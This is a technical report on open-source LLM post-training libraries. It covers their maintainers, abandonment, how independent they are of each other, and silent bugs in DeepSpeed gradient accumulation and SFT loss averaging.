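The paper's seven authors came from several organizations. Xibin Wu worked at ByteDance, Zilin Zhu at Tencent, Weixun Wang at NetEase's Fuxi AI Lab and Yu Cao at Alibaba. Hu and the other two named no employer and gave their affiliation only as "OpenRLHF Team". A change of strategy at one company would therefore be less likely to end OpenRLHF than TRL, but no company has publicly committed to keeping people on the project. OpenRLHF asks for donations through Open Collective, and Netmind.AI supplied GPUs for developing one feature.

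One person, probably Hu, had made nearly half of OpenRLHF's commits by April 2025. Ecosyste.ms counted 852 commits from 41 people, and its Development Distribution Score of 0.51 means that the top committer had made 414 of them. The service found no governance document, no security policy and no file assigning reviewers to parts of the code. People who want to join the team can open an issue on GitHub or write to Hu's personal email address, which OpenRLHF still listed as its contact in October 2026.

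Socket's *openrlhf* shows one account that could publish releases on the Python Package Index in August 2025, when TRL had three. If a release had been faulty and the account's owner unreachable, other members of the team could have fixed the code on GitHub but could not have published the corrected version on the Index. Users who install the package from the Index, as is usual, would have kept getting the faulty version.

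OpenRLHF was still active in late 2026. In September the team added FlashREINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that needs only one answer per prompt, and by October the library had reached version 0.11.2. But it has also dropped some methods. In 2024 it offered KTO, rejection sampling (training on the best of several generated answers) and a variant of SFT that uses quality labels. Its current list of methods outside reinforcement learning contains only SFT, reward modeling, DPO and two close variants of DPO. Dropping methods is a sensible way for a small team to limit its work, but anyone who built a study on one of them now has to use an old version or another library.

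The project's newest part, Molt, may add to that work. Molt is an alternative to DeepSpeed, the distributed trainer that OpenRLHF has used from the start. OpenRLHF advertises it as more powerful and able to train models with hundreds of billions of parameters. It runs on Automodel, probably the NVIDIA package of that name that verl also supports. Users can keep their usual workflow, but somebody has to check that the same training method gives the same results with Molt as with DeepSpeed.

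OpenRLHF's self-compiled list of users includes ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the Allen Institute for AI. Google was on the list in August 2025 but not in October 2026. Use in research and teaching is easier to trace. A group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology used OpenRLHF to reproduce DeepSeek's R1 training on small models, and Carnegie Mellon University used it as a teaching example in a 2025 language-processing course.

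### verl, from ByteDance to "the verl community"

ByteDance's Seed team built verl as the open version of HybridFlow, a system it described in a 2024 paper. One central program controls the order of the steps, such as writing answers, scoring them and updating the model, while the GPUs that share a model coordinate among themselves. A researcher can therefore change the algorithm in a few lines without touching the code that spreads a model across hundreds of GPUs.

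ByteDance used verl to train its reasoning model Seed-Thinking-v1.5. The project's maintainers also list Alibaba's Qwen team, Moonshot AI, Microsoft Research, Amazon and NVIDIA's researchers among those that have adopted or contributed to verl, but don't specify which each of them did.

ByteDance's involvement in verl was obvious at first. The repository appeared in October 2024 under the account of Volcano Engine, the company's cloud business, after which verl is named. According to Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / volcengine / verl issue stats*, three maintainers had opened 62 of the 80 pull requests by January 2025. One of them used the name eric-haibin-lin, and verl's page gave job applicants a ByteDance address for Haibin Lin.

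The project then grew quickly. Guo's conference presentation *verl* (September 2025) reported 1,900 pull requests and more than 360 contributors. In January 2026 the developers moved the repository from Volcano Engine's account to a new one called verl-project. ByteDance's *verl 0.8.0* (2026), the package page for the June release, describes the library as started by the Seed team and "maintained by the verl community". The page also lists the package's author as "Bytedance - Seed - MLSys" and ends with a recruitment notice for the Seed team.

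By version 0.8.0, many more people were writing verl's code. The first 225 changes in the release notes came from more than 100 people, and the nine most frequent contributors wrote 63 of those changes, or 28%. Of the three people who had dominated verl in January 2025, one wrote two of the 225 changes and the other two wrote none. In TRL, nine people opened half of the pull requests, although that figure covers the library's recorded history rather than a single release, so the comparison is not strict.

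The most frequent contributor was wuxibin89, with 14 changes, or 6% of the total. This is almost certainly Xibin Wu, who is listed as a ByteDance employee on the OpenRLHF paper and also co-wrote the HybridFlow paper. Wu's changes included some of the largest. One introduced a new main trainer, and another retired the older code for running training on FSDP and Megatron. Many other people fixed an example script or a line of documentation. Judging by the content of the changes, Wu would be much harder to replace than the 6% share suggests.

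Much of the community's work also has little to do with training methods. About 46 of the 225 titles mention Ascend, Huawei's line of AI chips, or NPUs, the general name for chips of that type. Others concern NVIDIA's text-generation engine or the automated tests. Only nine have the project's label for algorithms, and seven people wrote them. The label may miss some relevant work, since a change to the trainer can also alter the loss. Still, a library can have hundreds of contributors and only a few who regularly work on the mathematics.

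Outsiders do find serious problems. One of the 225 changes fixed a silent failure in the scoring of mathematical answers, which affected processes started by Ray. A timer meant to stop the checker from running too long caused the failure. The contributor who removed it has no other change among the 225, and a second person later put a working time limit back. The fix didn't depend on ByteDance, and it was important because in reinforcement learning, a model trained with wrong scores learns the wrong behavior.

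It is unclear whether ByteDance employees still do most of the merging, because the release notes list who wrote each change but not who accepted it. In April 2025 Ecosyste.ms found no file assigning reviewers to parts of verl's code. Such a file now seems to exist, since version 0.8.0 updated the code owners for the Ascend files. This suggests the project has made specialists responsible for at least some areas. The text-generation engine vLLM is much more open about this, and its *Committers* document lists who can accept changes and which area each person looks after.

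The phrase "maintained by the verl community" accurately describes who writes the code, but it is unproven that the community also controls it. Moving the project to a neutral-sounding account doesn't prove community control either, because the same people may administer both the old and new accounts.

Releases are no easier to trace. Neither verl 0.9.1 nor OpenRLHF 0.11.2 used Trusted Publishing, which lets a project's automated build publish each version directly. Somebody uploaded the files with an ordinary upload tool instead. Users of verl also have no provenance record linking the file they download to the public code that produced it.

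verl's developers were busy throughout 2026. Good First Issue's *Repository Issues*, a directory for new contributors, listed 125 merged pull requests in 30 days that summer, with an average wait of a little over three days. By November verl had reached version 0.9.1, and its developers had moved work on image generation, robotics and agents into separate repositories. This pace makes old experiments harder to repeat. Version 0.8.0 alone marked the library's main PPO program as outdated and removed several older interfaces. As a partial remedy, each of verl's ready-made research recipes now comes with a file that records which version of verl it needs.

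### LLaMA-Factory and its main maintainer

LLaMA-Factory has nearly four times as many GitHub stars as TRL. It lets people fine-tune many kinds of models, including ones that take images, with a single script, and it doesn't require cluster software such as Ray. It is for users who want to adapt an existing model without writing a training program.

LLaMA-Factory's main maintainer is a developer with the GitHub name hiyouga. By November 2025, Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / hiyouga issue stats* had recorded 222 contributions to the project by hiyouga, apparently all but two of them pull requests. These statistics don't show hiyouga's employer or share of the project's total work, but they give some idea of how the work is done. Across all projects, hiyouga had opened 305 pull requests, 86% of them as the repository's owner. The pull requests took about eight hours to close and received 0.3 comments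 on average, and 95% were merged.

If an owner merges a change within hours and without written discussion, probably nobody else has checked it closely. HollowMan6, who contributes to many open-source AI projects but seldom owns them, had opened a similar number of pull requests by the same date. Those, by contrast, took about a month to close and drew 2.3 comments each, according to Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / HollowMan6 issue stats*. The figures for hiyouga may leave out conversations held elsewhere, and many of the changes may have been trivial. Hiyouga's speed also means that users who report a fault can hope for a quick fix, as long as hiyouga is available.

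In March 2026 LLaMA-Factory was still receiving commits, but its last numbered release was three months old. People who installed it from PyPI were missing three months of fixes. The latest code on GitHub included them, along with any new bugs.

### The same people in several libraries

Wu, an author of both the OpenRLHF and verl papers, is the clearest link between the two libraries. verl's developers credit OpenRLHF, DeepSpeed-Chat and NVIDIA's NeMo-Aligner as the inspirations for its design. OpenRLHF's developers consulted the code of DeepSpeed-Chat and another early library, ColossalChat, when they began.

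The developer HollowMan6 has also worked on both projects, and by November 2025 had opened 38 pull requests to OpenRLHF and four to verl. Ecosyste.ms listed HollowMan6 as a maintainer of OpenRLHF, but no longer an active one. HollowMan6 wrote seven of the first 225 changes in verl's June 2026 release, and only two people wrote more. One of those seven changes added IcePop, a method that ignores tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the trainer and the text-generation engine. OpenRLHF also offers IcePop.

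LLaMA-Factory's main maintainer, hiyouga, is also active in verl. Ecosyste.ms counted 17 contributions by hiyouga to verl and listed the developer as an active maintainer. It counted another 41 to EasyR1, hiyouga's own verl-based library for training models that handle both text and images.

One person's code can also spread as a dependency. Zilin Zhu, the OpenRLHF author from Tencent, hosts a small package called ring-flash-attention on a personal GitHub account. It divides very long texts among several GPUs, and OpenRLHF users have to install it if they want that feature. HollowMan6 has also contributed to the package.

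### How independent the libraries are

Researchers sometimes treat a result as more reliable if it holds up in a second library, but this only works if the second library computes the result independently. LLaMA-Factory often doesn't, according to Hugging Face's comparison, because it runs PPO and its preference methods through TRL.

| Method | TRL | OpenRLHF | verl | LLaMA-Factory | Separate versions |
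|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Own code | Own code | Own code | Not offered | 3 |
| PPO | Own code | Own code | Own code | Uses TRL | 3 |
| DPO | Own code | Own code | Not offered | Uses TRL | 2 |
| KTO | Own code | No longer offered | Not offered | Uses TRL | 1 |

Suppose a team trains a model with TRL's KTO trainer, finds that the model refuses fewer dangerous requests, and gets the same result in LLaMA-Factory. The second run is useful evidence that the team prepared its data properly and that the first result wasn't a fluke. It is weak evidence that the KTO loss was implemented correctly, because the same mistake in TRL could affect both runs.

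Separate code is better, but it isn't necessarily independent. If two libraries each have a 5% chance of getting some detail wrong, and the chances are unrelated, both will be wrong in one case out of 400. Suppose instead that half of each library's risk comes from something they share, such as an author with a mistaken idea of the method or an older library that both teams consulted. Both will then be wrong in about one case out of 39, roughly ten times as often. Nobody has measured the real figures for these libraries. The calculation only shows that moderate overlap can remove most of the benefit of checking one library against another.

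Shared authors probably matter less than shared code. Wu worked on both OpenRLHF and verl but did not necessarily write both versions of the PPO loss, and more than 100 other people worked on a single verl release. Both libraries can use the same upstream software, vLLM and Transformers. Several libraries have also had the same fault in how they averaged the loss.

Disagreement between libraries can also be hard to interpret. OpenRLHF deliberately changes the original RLOO algorithm by applying a penalty at every token and adding PPO's clipping, so its results may differ from another library's even when both work as their developers intended.

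Despite these limits, comparisons can uncover errors. When Hu and colleagues compared OpenRLHF with DeepSpeed-Chat in 2024, they had to fix bugs in DeepSpeed-Chat before it would run properly with Llama 2. Those bugs were obvious, but to find a silent one, researchers would need to give two libraries the same model, data and random choices and compare the losses token by token. For GRPO, TRL and verl are probably a better pair to test than OpenRLHF and verl, because their histories have less in common.

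The overlap between projects can also preserve knowledge when a library is abandoned. If OpenRLHF lost Hu, at least two people who know its code well would still be working on similar problems in verl. They could rescue OpenRLHF or help its users move. Like most of the rescuers in Avelino and colleagues' survey, they use this kind of software themselves. They can also copy a bug fix from one library to another, or fix the bug at its source. HollowMan6 had opened seven pull requests each to DeepSpeed and Ray by November 2025, and nine to vLLM.

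But these people have limited time, and a bus factor calculated for a single project doesn't show how many other projects depend on them. If hiyouga stopped working on open-source software, LLaMA-Factory and EasyR1 would both lose their main developer, and verl would lose a maintainer.

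## torchtune, torchforge and trlX: what happens when development stops

A library can lose its developers even if none of them changes jobs. In 2025 Meta's PyTorch team stopped work on torchtune, a post-training library with more than 150 contributors, to build a replacement, torchforge. The team paused work on torchforge too, after less than a year. Activity on trlX, an older library, stopped in January 2024. People kept finding torchtune and trlX long afterwards, although hardly anyone was maintaining the code.

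### The end of torchtune

Meta's team began torchtune in late 2023, when many practitioners could not afford to rent powerful GPUs. With torchtune, users could fine-tune an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on one consumer graphics card. When PyTorch introduced the alpha version, it promised to add more models and training methods within weeks. By 2025 the library had 21 recipes (complete training programs that users can edit) for methods ranging from SFT to RLHF.

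By the usual measures, torchtune was very healthy. Ecosyste.ms' *torchtune*, a snapshot from 2025, lists 1,248 commits from 142 people, about 696,000 downloads in a month, and a high Development Distribution Score of 0.86.

Then the team announced that it was stopping active development "effective immediately". In *The future of torchtune*, a notice signed by seven team members, ebsmothers explained that models had grown and interest had shifted to agents and reinforcement learning. The team wanted to serve those needs with a new product in a new repository. The team would fix critical bugs and security problems in torchtune during 2025 and keep answering questions, but add no new features.

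No one could have predicted this from a bus factor, because the people who knew the code were still around but their employer had given them other work. The seven signers had made about 755 of the commits. Counting them as one contributor lowers the distribution score from 0.86 to 0.40, and adding other Meta employees would lower it further. That calculation shows how much of the work depended on one company, but not how likely the company was to change its plans.

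The fixes promised for 2025 probably never reached most users. According to Hugging Face, torchtune's last release was 11 months old on March 31, 2026, so it dates from about April 2025. The team was still adding support for new models in May, so the announcement came after that release. Anyone who installed torchtune the usual way from the Python Package Index got that release, without any later fixes.

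The package still had about 371,000 downloads in the month before Hugging Face's count, little more than half the 2025 figure but over three times as many as verl. Much of this may have come from automated systems that nobody had reconfigured. Somebody had also made a commit to the repository the week before the count.

In May 2026 some of the developers published *torchtune* (Obozov, Griot and colleagues, 2026), a paper that calls the library "a practical foundation for reproducible LLM post-training research". It doesn't mention that development had stopped, although at least five of the notice's seven signers are among its authors. The paper gives good reasons to choose torchtune. In one test on a single GPU, the library trained an eight-billion-parameter model at about 3,800 tokens per second, compared with 1,900 for Axolotl. But the newest models it supports, Llama 4 and Qwen 3, were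 about a year old when the paper came out.

### torchforge, the replacement

*Introducing torchforge* (PyTorch, October 22, 2025) described a library meant to let researchers write a reinforcement learning algorithm in a few lines, while other software handled failures, moved parameters between machines and distributed the work. It used Monarch for coordination, vLLM for text generation and Meta's torchtitan for training very large models. PyTorch called torchforge experimental and promised to support early users as the library changed.

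For many torchtune users, torchforge was a poor substitute. One example in the announcement reserves 128 GPUs just for generating answers, and even the small introductory GRPO run needs two, according to PyTorch's *torchforge* README.

In *PyTorch-Native RL & Agentic Development At scale*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, Meta engineer Testuggine (2025) still described torchforge as one of the two parts of the team's strategy. Meanwhile, torchtitan gained its own GRPO code, built on the same components. Contributors from Intel, who had been adapting torchforge to the company's GPUs, noticed that activity had slowed and asked the maintainers whether torchforge was "still the right place to invest" or whether they should move to torchtitan.

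PyTorch eventually paused torchforge and moved the work into torchtitan, though the exact date is unclear. The technology consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) still listed torchforge as worth assessing on April 15, 2026, with no mention of a pause. SourcePulse's *torchforge* mentions the pause and dates from when the repository was 11 months old, so the pause came by October 2026. A team that followed Meta's plans from the start would have had to change libraries twice in little more than a year. PyTorch describes torchtitan as "under extensive development" and recommends running it on nightly builds of PyTorch, test versions that change every day.

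### trlX, which stopped without a notice

CarperAI, a lab within the volunteer research collective EleutherAI, released trlX in 2022. CarperAI called it the first public RLHF code that could train models with billions of parameters. TRL initially inspired trlX, and TRL's founder, Leandro von Werra, contributed to it.

Much of the money probably came from Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. According to TechTarget's *AI groups work to tune, release large language models*, Stability AI supported EleutherAI. Humanloop, a partner in CarperAI's first big project, described it as a partnership with Stability AI. In *trlX*, Castricato (2023) lists past jobs as head of language models at Stability AI and team lead at CarperAI, so the two organizations also shared a leader.

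By December 2023 Castricato had left both roles. That month Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) presented the library at a major language-processing conference in their paper *trlX*. The code was last changed on January 8, 2024, and Good First Issue still listed that date in July 2026. The timing suggests that the team had broken up, but the project's README, CarperAI's *Transformer Reinforcement Learning X*, has no notice that work has stopped.

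A newcomer could easily miss that trlX's development had stopped. In a later year with no commits, Ecosyste.ms recorded 244 new stars and 26 new forks. People opened seven issues, and nobody replied. The lifetime distribution score was still 0.84, and Good First Issue still recommended that beginners take on a trlX task from February 2023.

It is harder to show that researchers kept training models with trlX. *InstructPatentGPT* (2024), a study of language models for patents, listed trlX as an option five months after the library's last change but used TRL. trlX cuts off prompts and answers that exceed a set length, and a safety study cited this as normal practice after development had stopped.

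### NVIDIA's more orderly replacement

NVIDIA handled the end of NeMo-Aligner better. The company had used this library to train the Instruct and Reward versions of Nemotron-4-340B, a very large open-weight model. According to NVIDIA's *NeMo-Aligner*, the company stopped actively maintaining the library on May 15, 2025, and told users to switch to NeMo RL, which was already available. Six months later it archived the repository, so people could still read and copy the code but no longer change it there.

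| Library | Main backer | End of active development | What users learned from the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| trlX | Probably Stability AI | January 2024 | Nothing |
| NeMo-Aligner | NVIDIA | May 2025 | Switch to NeMo RL |
| torchtune | Meta | 2025 | A new product would follow |
| torchforge | Meta | By October 2026 | Work had moved to torchtitan |

The new library, NeMo RL, has lasted so far. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (Pan, 2026) examined seven reinforcement learning libraries in October 2026, including NeMo RL. Switching still took effort, because NeMo RL uses Ray to coordinate training and users had to rebuild their setups around Ray. Ecosyste.ms counted 122 open issues in NeMo-Aligner's repository after maintenance ended. Some of those problems may not exist in NeMo RL, but anyone with a half-finished project on NeMo-Aligner still had them.

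### What users lose

An abandoned library keeps working at first. Problems start when users want something it doesn't support, and how soon that happens depends on the library's design.

torchtune has its own code for every model family. This makes the code easy to read and modify, but somebody has to write a new definition whenever a company releases a model with a different structure. trlX loads models through Transformers, whose developers add new ones all the time. Its users might therefore only need a newer version of Transformers, but trlX's list of requirements specifies version 4.21.2, which is older than the first Llama model. A user who installs a newer version has to find out what breaks.

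An abandoned library also stops gaining new training methods. GSPO, a variant of GRPO, reached TRL three days after its paper appeared in July 2025, and all seven libraries in Pan's study now include it. The only reinforcement learning methods in trlX's README are PPO and ILQL, an older method that learns from a fixed set of scored answers. Still, users of an abandoned library miss fewer methods than the number of new papers suggests. Of 1,598 papers that proposed a general method, Pan found that only 37 had reached any of the seven libraries.

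Libraries can also come to require incompatible versions of the packages they share. This happened in April 2025 in Llama Stack, a toolkit for building applications with Meta's models. Its text-generation part required version 0.5.0 of torchao, PyTorch's package for low-precision arithmetic, while its training part, which used torchtune, required 0.8.0. Only one version can be installed at a time, so the build failed. A developer fixed it by moving text generation to 0.8.0, which was easy because both parts had people working on them. If one part is abandoned, its requirements stay the same while other packages keep changing. In 2025 torchtune's developers tested it with PyTorch 2.6, and by May 2026 PyTorch had reached version 2.12.

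Freezing every package at a working version avoids such conflicts, but it also keeps out security fixes.

When a library's development stops, each user has to deal with its faults. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) reports two in TRIL, a small reinforcement learning library. One involved gradient accumulation, which means adding up the gradients of several small batches before updating the model once. TRIL ignored the number of batches that users had chosen and always set it to one in DeepSpeed.

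The other fault was in gradient clipping, which shrinks a gradient if it is too large. TRIL clipped the gradients of the language model and the value model together. If the limit is 1 and the gradients have sizes 10 for the value model and 1 for the language model, clipping divides both by about 10. The language model's gradient then shrinks to 0.1, although it was within the limit by itself. The researchers corrected both faults in their own copy and described the changes in an appendix. When a library is abandoned, no new release brings a fix like this to other users, so they have to discover the fault themselves or happen to read the appendix.

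Old results become harder to rerun, though not always because a library was abandoned. The Python Package Index keeps old versions, so a researcher with a complete list of the package versions used can often rebuild the original setup, at least until new hardware requires a newer PyTorch. Without the list, the researcher has to guess which versions worked together. For rerunning old results, an abandoned library can even be easier to use than a fast-changing one like verl, because its code stays the same.

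### Did anyone continue the code?

The licenses of torchtune and trlX allow anyone to fork the code, which means copying it and developing it separately, but no fork of either library seems to have become an established successor. Ecosyste.ms counted 668 forks of torchtune and 477 of trlX. GitHub users normally create a fork just to propose a change to the original, though, and many forks never change. The Package Index lists a package called "forked-torchtune", but it is numbered 0.0.0, had six downloads in a month and dates from before the torchtune team stopped work.

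Companies do maintain forks when they need them for their own work. AMD has a version of torchtitan optimized for its GPUs. Arcee AI, which trains open-weight models, maintains a public fork of NeMo RL for internal use and warns that it won't provide support. Both forks follow projects that are still active, so the companies can copy most improvements from the original. Anyone who forked torchtune would have to do all the work themselves, because its development has stopped.

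For torchtune, a handover within the project was more promising. The agenda for PyTorch's *Core Maintainer Meeting Aug 15th, 2025* (2025) included the nomination of "Mark O" as a torchtune maintainer, almost certainly Mark Obozov, the first author of the 2026 paper. A new maintainer inside the project can keep its name, its users and possibly its place on the Package Index, while someone who forks it has to persuade users to move. The nomination may explain why the repository still received commits in 2026, but by March those commits had not led to a new release.

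Users may not have suffered much harm, despite the lack of successors. TRL, Axolotl and others offer many of the same methods, and for most people switching is less work than maintaining a library. Teams that have to finish a project on the old code can also patch a private copy, as the TRIL users did. But such repairs rarely spread. Pan cites earlier research which found that few people who fork machine-learning papers' repositories change the code, and even fewer send their changes back.

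## Dropped gradients and misweighted losses in supervised fine-tuning

TRIL is a small library, so its faults probably affected few people. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) reported two faults in much more popular software. One was in DeepSpeed, the distributed trainer that several training libraries use, and the other was in how some of these libraries average the loss. Both weakened SFT without stopping a run. Researchers had compared new training methods with models trained with the faulty code, which made the new methods look better than they were.

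### How DeepSpeed lost part of each batch

When a batch is too large for a GPU's memory, gradient accumulation lets a library split it into micro-batches. Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation* gives the example of a GPU that processes eight texts at a time. After four micro-batches, the update should be the same as if the GPU had processed all 32 texts together.

DeepSpeed has other ways to save memory. Stage 1 of its ZeRO system divides the optimizer's records among the GPUs, stage 2 also divides the gradients, and stage 3 divides the model's parameters too. Users can also offload the optimizer, moving its records to the computer's ordinary memory and its calculations to the CPU. Adam, the most common optimizer, typically needs about 84 gigabytes for a seven-billion-parameter model, so a run may be possible only with offloading. People with few GPUs have the most reason to use it.

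With offloading in stages 1 and 2, DeepSpeed stores a running sum of the gradients in CPU memory. After each micro-batch, it should fetch the sum, add the new gradient on the GPU and copy the result back. But from September 2024, the code copied the result back only for the first micro-batch, so DeepSpeed added each later gradient to the stored one but never saved the new total. In the table, G1 to G4 are the gradients of four micro-batches.

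| Micro-batch | Total on the GPU, faulty code | Sum stored on the CPU, faulty code | Total on the GPU, correct code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | G1 | G1 | G1 |
| 2 | G1 + G2 | G1 | G1 + G2 |
| 3 | G1 + G3 | G1 | G1 + G2 + G3 |
| 4 | G1 + G4 | G1 | G1 + G2 + G3 + G4 |

Limozin and colleagues write in their abstract that DeepSpeed dropped the intermediate micro-batches, but in their detailed explanation they write that only the first one reached the optimizer. The rest of the code supports the abstract. In DeepSpeed's versions from before the fault and after the repair, the total on the GPU goes straight to the optimizer after the last micro-batch. The faulty code would therefore have delivered G1 + G4. If so, a run with two micro-batches lost none, and a run with eight lost six.

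An incomplete sum can even have the wrong sign. Suppose the four gradients for one parameter are 0.3, −0.5, −0.4 and 0.2. Their sum is −0.4, but if the middle two are dropped, the sum is +0.5, and the optimizer would tend to move the parameter in the opposite direction.

Splitting a batch into more micro-batches caused more of its gradients to be dropped. For example, a batch of 64 examples on four GPUs, each processing one example at a time, takes 16 micro-batches, and 14 of them would have no effect. The model would learn from only eight of the 64 examples. The total gradient would also be too small, though this probably did less harm, because Adam adjusts for the usual size of each parameter's gradient.

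The fault could affect any library that used DeepSpeed's stage 1 or 2 with an offloaded optimizer. Limozin and colleagues name TRL, OpenRLHF and LLaMA-Factory. Users of these libraries were affected only if they turned on offloading and split their batches. The version of ByteDance's verl in the study was not affected because it did not use DeepSpeed.

### A repair that introduced the fault

The change that misplaced the copy instruction was meant to fix gradient accumulation. Its description, *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload*, says that DeepSpeed was numbering its micro-batches inconsistently. With four micro-batches, it counted from 1 to 4 for the first update and from 0 to 3 for every later one. The description also treats the old code's repeated copying as a mistake, because it assumes that DeepSpeed adds the gradients in CPU memory, where the sum would be safe without another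 copy. DeepSpeed actually adds them on the GPU, so the sum is lost unless DeepSpeed copies it back.

The old code seems to have handled this correctly, so the repair probably introduced the error. A 2024 version in DeepSpeed's documentation copied the sum back after every micro-batch except the last. After the last, it passed the total, which included all four gradients, directly to the optimizer. The inconsistent numbering also looks harmless there, because it only caused the first gradient to be added to a block of zeros.

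The description credits two co-authors, but GitHub can add such a credit for a very small edit, so this doesn't show that anyone else checked the calculation. The description also doesn't mention a new test. A comment on the original pull request had already pointed out the problem, according to DeepSpeed's *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm*, the description of the eventual correction. If the comment came after the change was accepted, the maintainers may have missed it. The fault stayed in the code for about a year and a half.

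Ordinary tests could easily have missed the fault too, because the program ran to the end, the loss fell and the model improved. To detect it, a test would have to turn on offloading, use at least three micro-batches and compare the result with a run that kept the optimizer on the GPU. An earlier problem with offloading and gradient accumulation, in January 2021, was easy to notice because it crashed the program. A developer who worked on Hugging Face's support for DeepSpeed wrote then that they hadn't tried the combination yet, according to a copy of the GitHub discussion on Lightrun.

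The correction moved the copy instruction out of the branch so that it runs after every micro-batch. DeepSpeed's maintainers had accepted it before the study appeared in April 2026. The description of the correction compares four runs: the faulty version, the corrected version, DeepSpeed without offloading, and verl with PyTorch's own distributed trainer, FSDP. The gradient norm, which measures the overall size of the gradient, was much too low in the faulty run and about the same in the other three.

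DeepSpeed's developers then found a related fault. When users set the number of accumulation steps to one but calculated several gradients themselves before each update, DeepSpeed with offloading kept only the last gradient. DeepSpeed's *Fix ZeRO-1/2 CPU-offloaded gradient loss with multiple backward() per step* reports a test on a small network with four gradients per update. Before the repair, some parameters differed from those of a run without offloading by up to 0.002, about twice the learning rate. Afterwards, the largest difference was under a hundred-millionth. The repair also added tests, including one that checks that the fault from September 2024 has not returned.

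A third fault affected versions 0.18.6 to 0.18.10. DeepSpeed left the last micro-batch out when it averaged the gradients across GPUs. DeepSpeed gives the error as a share of each update's gradient:

error = (number of GPUs − 1) / number of GPUs × 1 / number of micro-batches

With eight GPUs and four micro-batches, that is 7/8 × 1/4, or about 22%. Users could notice the fault because changing the micro-batch size made runs that should have been equivalent diverge. Limozin and colleagues used version 0.18.9, which is affected. Their corrected runs still matched verl's, so the fault probably had little or no effect on their results.

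### An average of averages

In SFT, the loss should be the average over all the answer tokens in a batch. Several libraries instead averaged each micro-batch separately and then averaged the results. The two calculations agree if every micro-batch contains the same number of answer tokens, but answers vary in length. If one micro-batch has 10 answer tokens and another has 90, the second method gives each token in the smaller micro-batch nine times as much weight as each token in the larger one.

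| | Short micro-batch | Long micro-batch |
|---|---|---|
| Answer tokens | 10 | 90 |
| Average loss per token | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Total loss | 20 | 90 |
| Correct weight of each token | 1/100 | 1/100 |
| Weight in the faulty calculation | 1/20 | 1/180 |

The correct loss is the total of 110 divided by 100 tokens, or 1.10. The faulty calculation averages the two micro-batches' losses, 2.0 and 1.0, to get 1.50, which gives each token in the short micro-batch nine times as much weight as a token in the long one. If a dataset mixes brief refusals with long helpful answers, the refusals could influence the model more than its developers intended. How much more would depend partly on which examples shared a micro-batch.

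The same error occurs when each GPU averages over its own tokens before the library averages across GPUs, so it can affect a run even without gradient accumulation. Limozin and colleagues trace the error to pretraining code. Developers usually pack pretraining text into blocks of equal length, which makes an average of averages correct. When developers reused the method for SFT, it was wrong in almost every step.

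Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (October 15, 2024) credits Zhaofeng with discovering the problem in 2021 and Benjamin Marie with rediscovering it the week before publication. Both had found that the loss was higher with gradient accumulation than when processing the whole batch at once. More precise arithmetic made no difference, which counted against rounding error, a popular explanation. Unsloth trained with the same total batch of 16 examples split in different ways, and the loss rose with the number of micro-batches. When the developers stopped dividing by the number of tokens, all the loss curves matched, which showed that the division was the cause.

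Unsloth also measured how far each run's trained parameters were from the full-batch result. The distance grew from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as the number of micro-batches increased, and the correction reduced it by more than a factor of ten. The fault therefore changed the trained parameters, but these measurements do not show whether it made the model worse.

Unsloth's proof that the faulty loss is always too high doesn't hold in general, because it assumes that every text has the same total loss, whatever its length. If the averages in the example are swapped, so that the short micro-batch has a loss of 1.0 per token and the long one 2.0, the correct loss is 1.90 and the faulty one is still 1.50. A user therefore can't recognize the fault just by looking for an unusually high loss.

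In a Hacker News discussion copied by NHacker Next, one user argued that the old calculation was a feature rather than a fault because it gave every example equal weight instead of every token. Daniel Han, one of Unsloth's founders, replied that training without gradient accumulation weights tokens equally, so the correction only made training with accumulation do the same. Han's answer is more convincing because gradient accumulation is supposed to save memory without changing what the model learns. Some developers may want each example to count equally, but the old code does that only if every micro-batch contains exactly one example. With larger micro-batches, an example's weight depends on which others it is grouped with.

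### Why the averaging error survived in other libraries

Two days after its announcement, Unsloth reported that it had helped Hugging Face correct its trainers. The Transformers trainer now first counts the tokens in all the micro-batches, then divides the summed loss by that number. The count has to leave out the first token of each text, because the model has no earlier token to predict it from. According to Hugging Face, a custom loss function has to take the token count as an input and divide by it. Otherwise the trainer divides by the number of micro-batches, so a loss function that averages over the tokens in each micro-batch can bring the old error back.

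Hugging Face's correction couldn't fix libraries that calculated the loss in their own code. verl's developers corrected theirs in November 2025, more than a year after Unsloth's announcement. OpenRLHF and LLaMA-Factory still had the error when Limozin and colleagues published their study in April 2026. The researchers had sent OpenRLHF a correction, in which each GPU adds up its losses, divides by the number of tokens on all GPUs and multiplies by the number of GPUs. If the short and long micro-batches in the example are on separate GPUs, the short one's loss is 20/100 × 2, or 0.4, and the long one's is 90/100 × 2, or 1.8. Averaging the two gives the correct loss of 1.10.

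NVIDIA's documentation page *Loss functions in NeMo RL* explains the problem using an example with 10 tokens in one micro-batch and six in the other. It points out that the calculation for each micro-batch requires the token counts of the others. Documenting this makes the error less likely to return when someone adds a new loss function.

Even a corrected library needs more work when the software around it changes. Unsloth later had to rewrite its patch because it conflicted with how the Transformers trainer scaled the loss. The new version turns off part of the trainer's handling of the loss so that Unsloth's takes precedence.

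### What the two faults cost

Limozin worked on the study for a master's thesis at the ETH AI Center in Zurich. The evidence came from comparing OpenRLHF with verl, which has its own SFT code and uses a different distributed trainer. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a math model from Alibaba, on about 46,000 math problems. Each problem came with a solution by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and the dataset's creators had removed solutions that were wrong or longer than 8,192 tokens. The team's standard SFT runs went through the data three times in batches of 64 examples.

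Limozin and colleagues used OpenRLHF to train four versions: one with both faults, two with a different fault corrected in each, and one with both corrected. They trained each version with three random seeds, the starting values that determine random choices such as data order. The averages in the table cover five math benchmarks and MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge.

| SFT version | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro | Average of all six | Standard deviation of the average |
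|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both faults | 25.8 | 85.9 | 43.8 | 48.3 | 0.8 |
| Only the averaging corrected | 28.7 | 85.5 | 44.0 | 49.1 | 0.9 |
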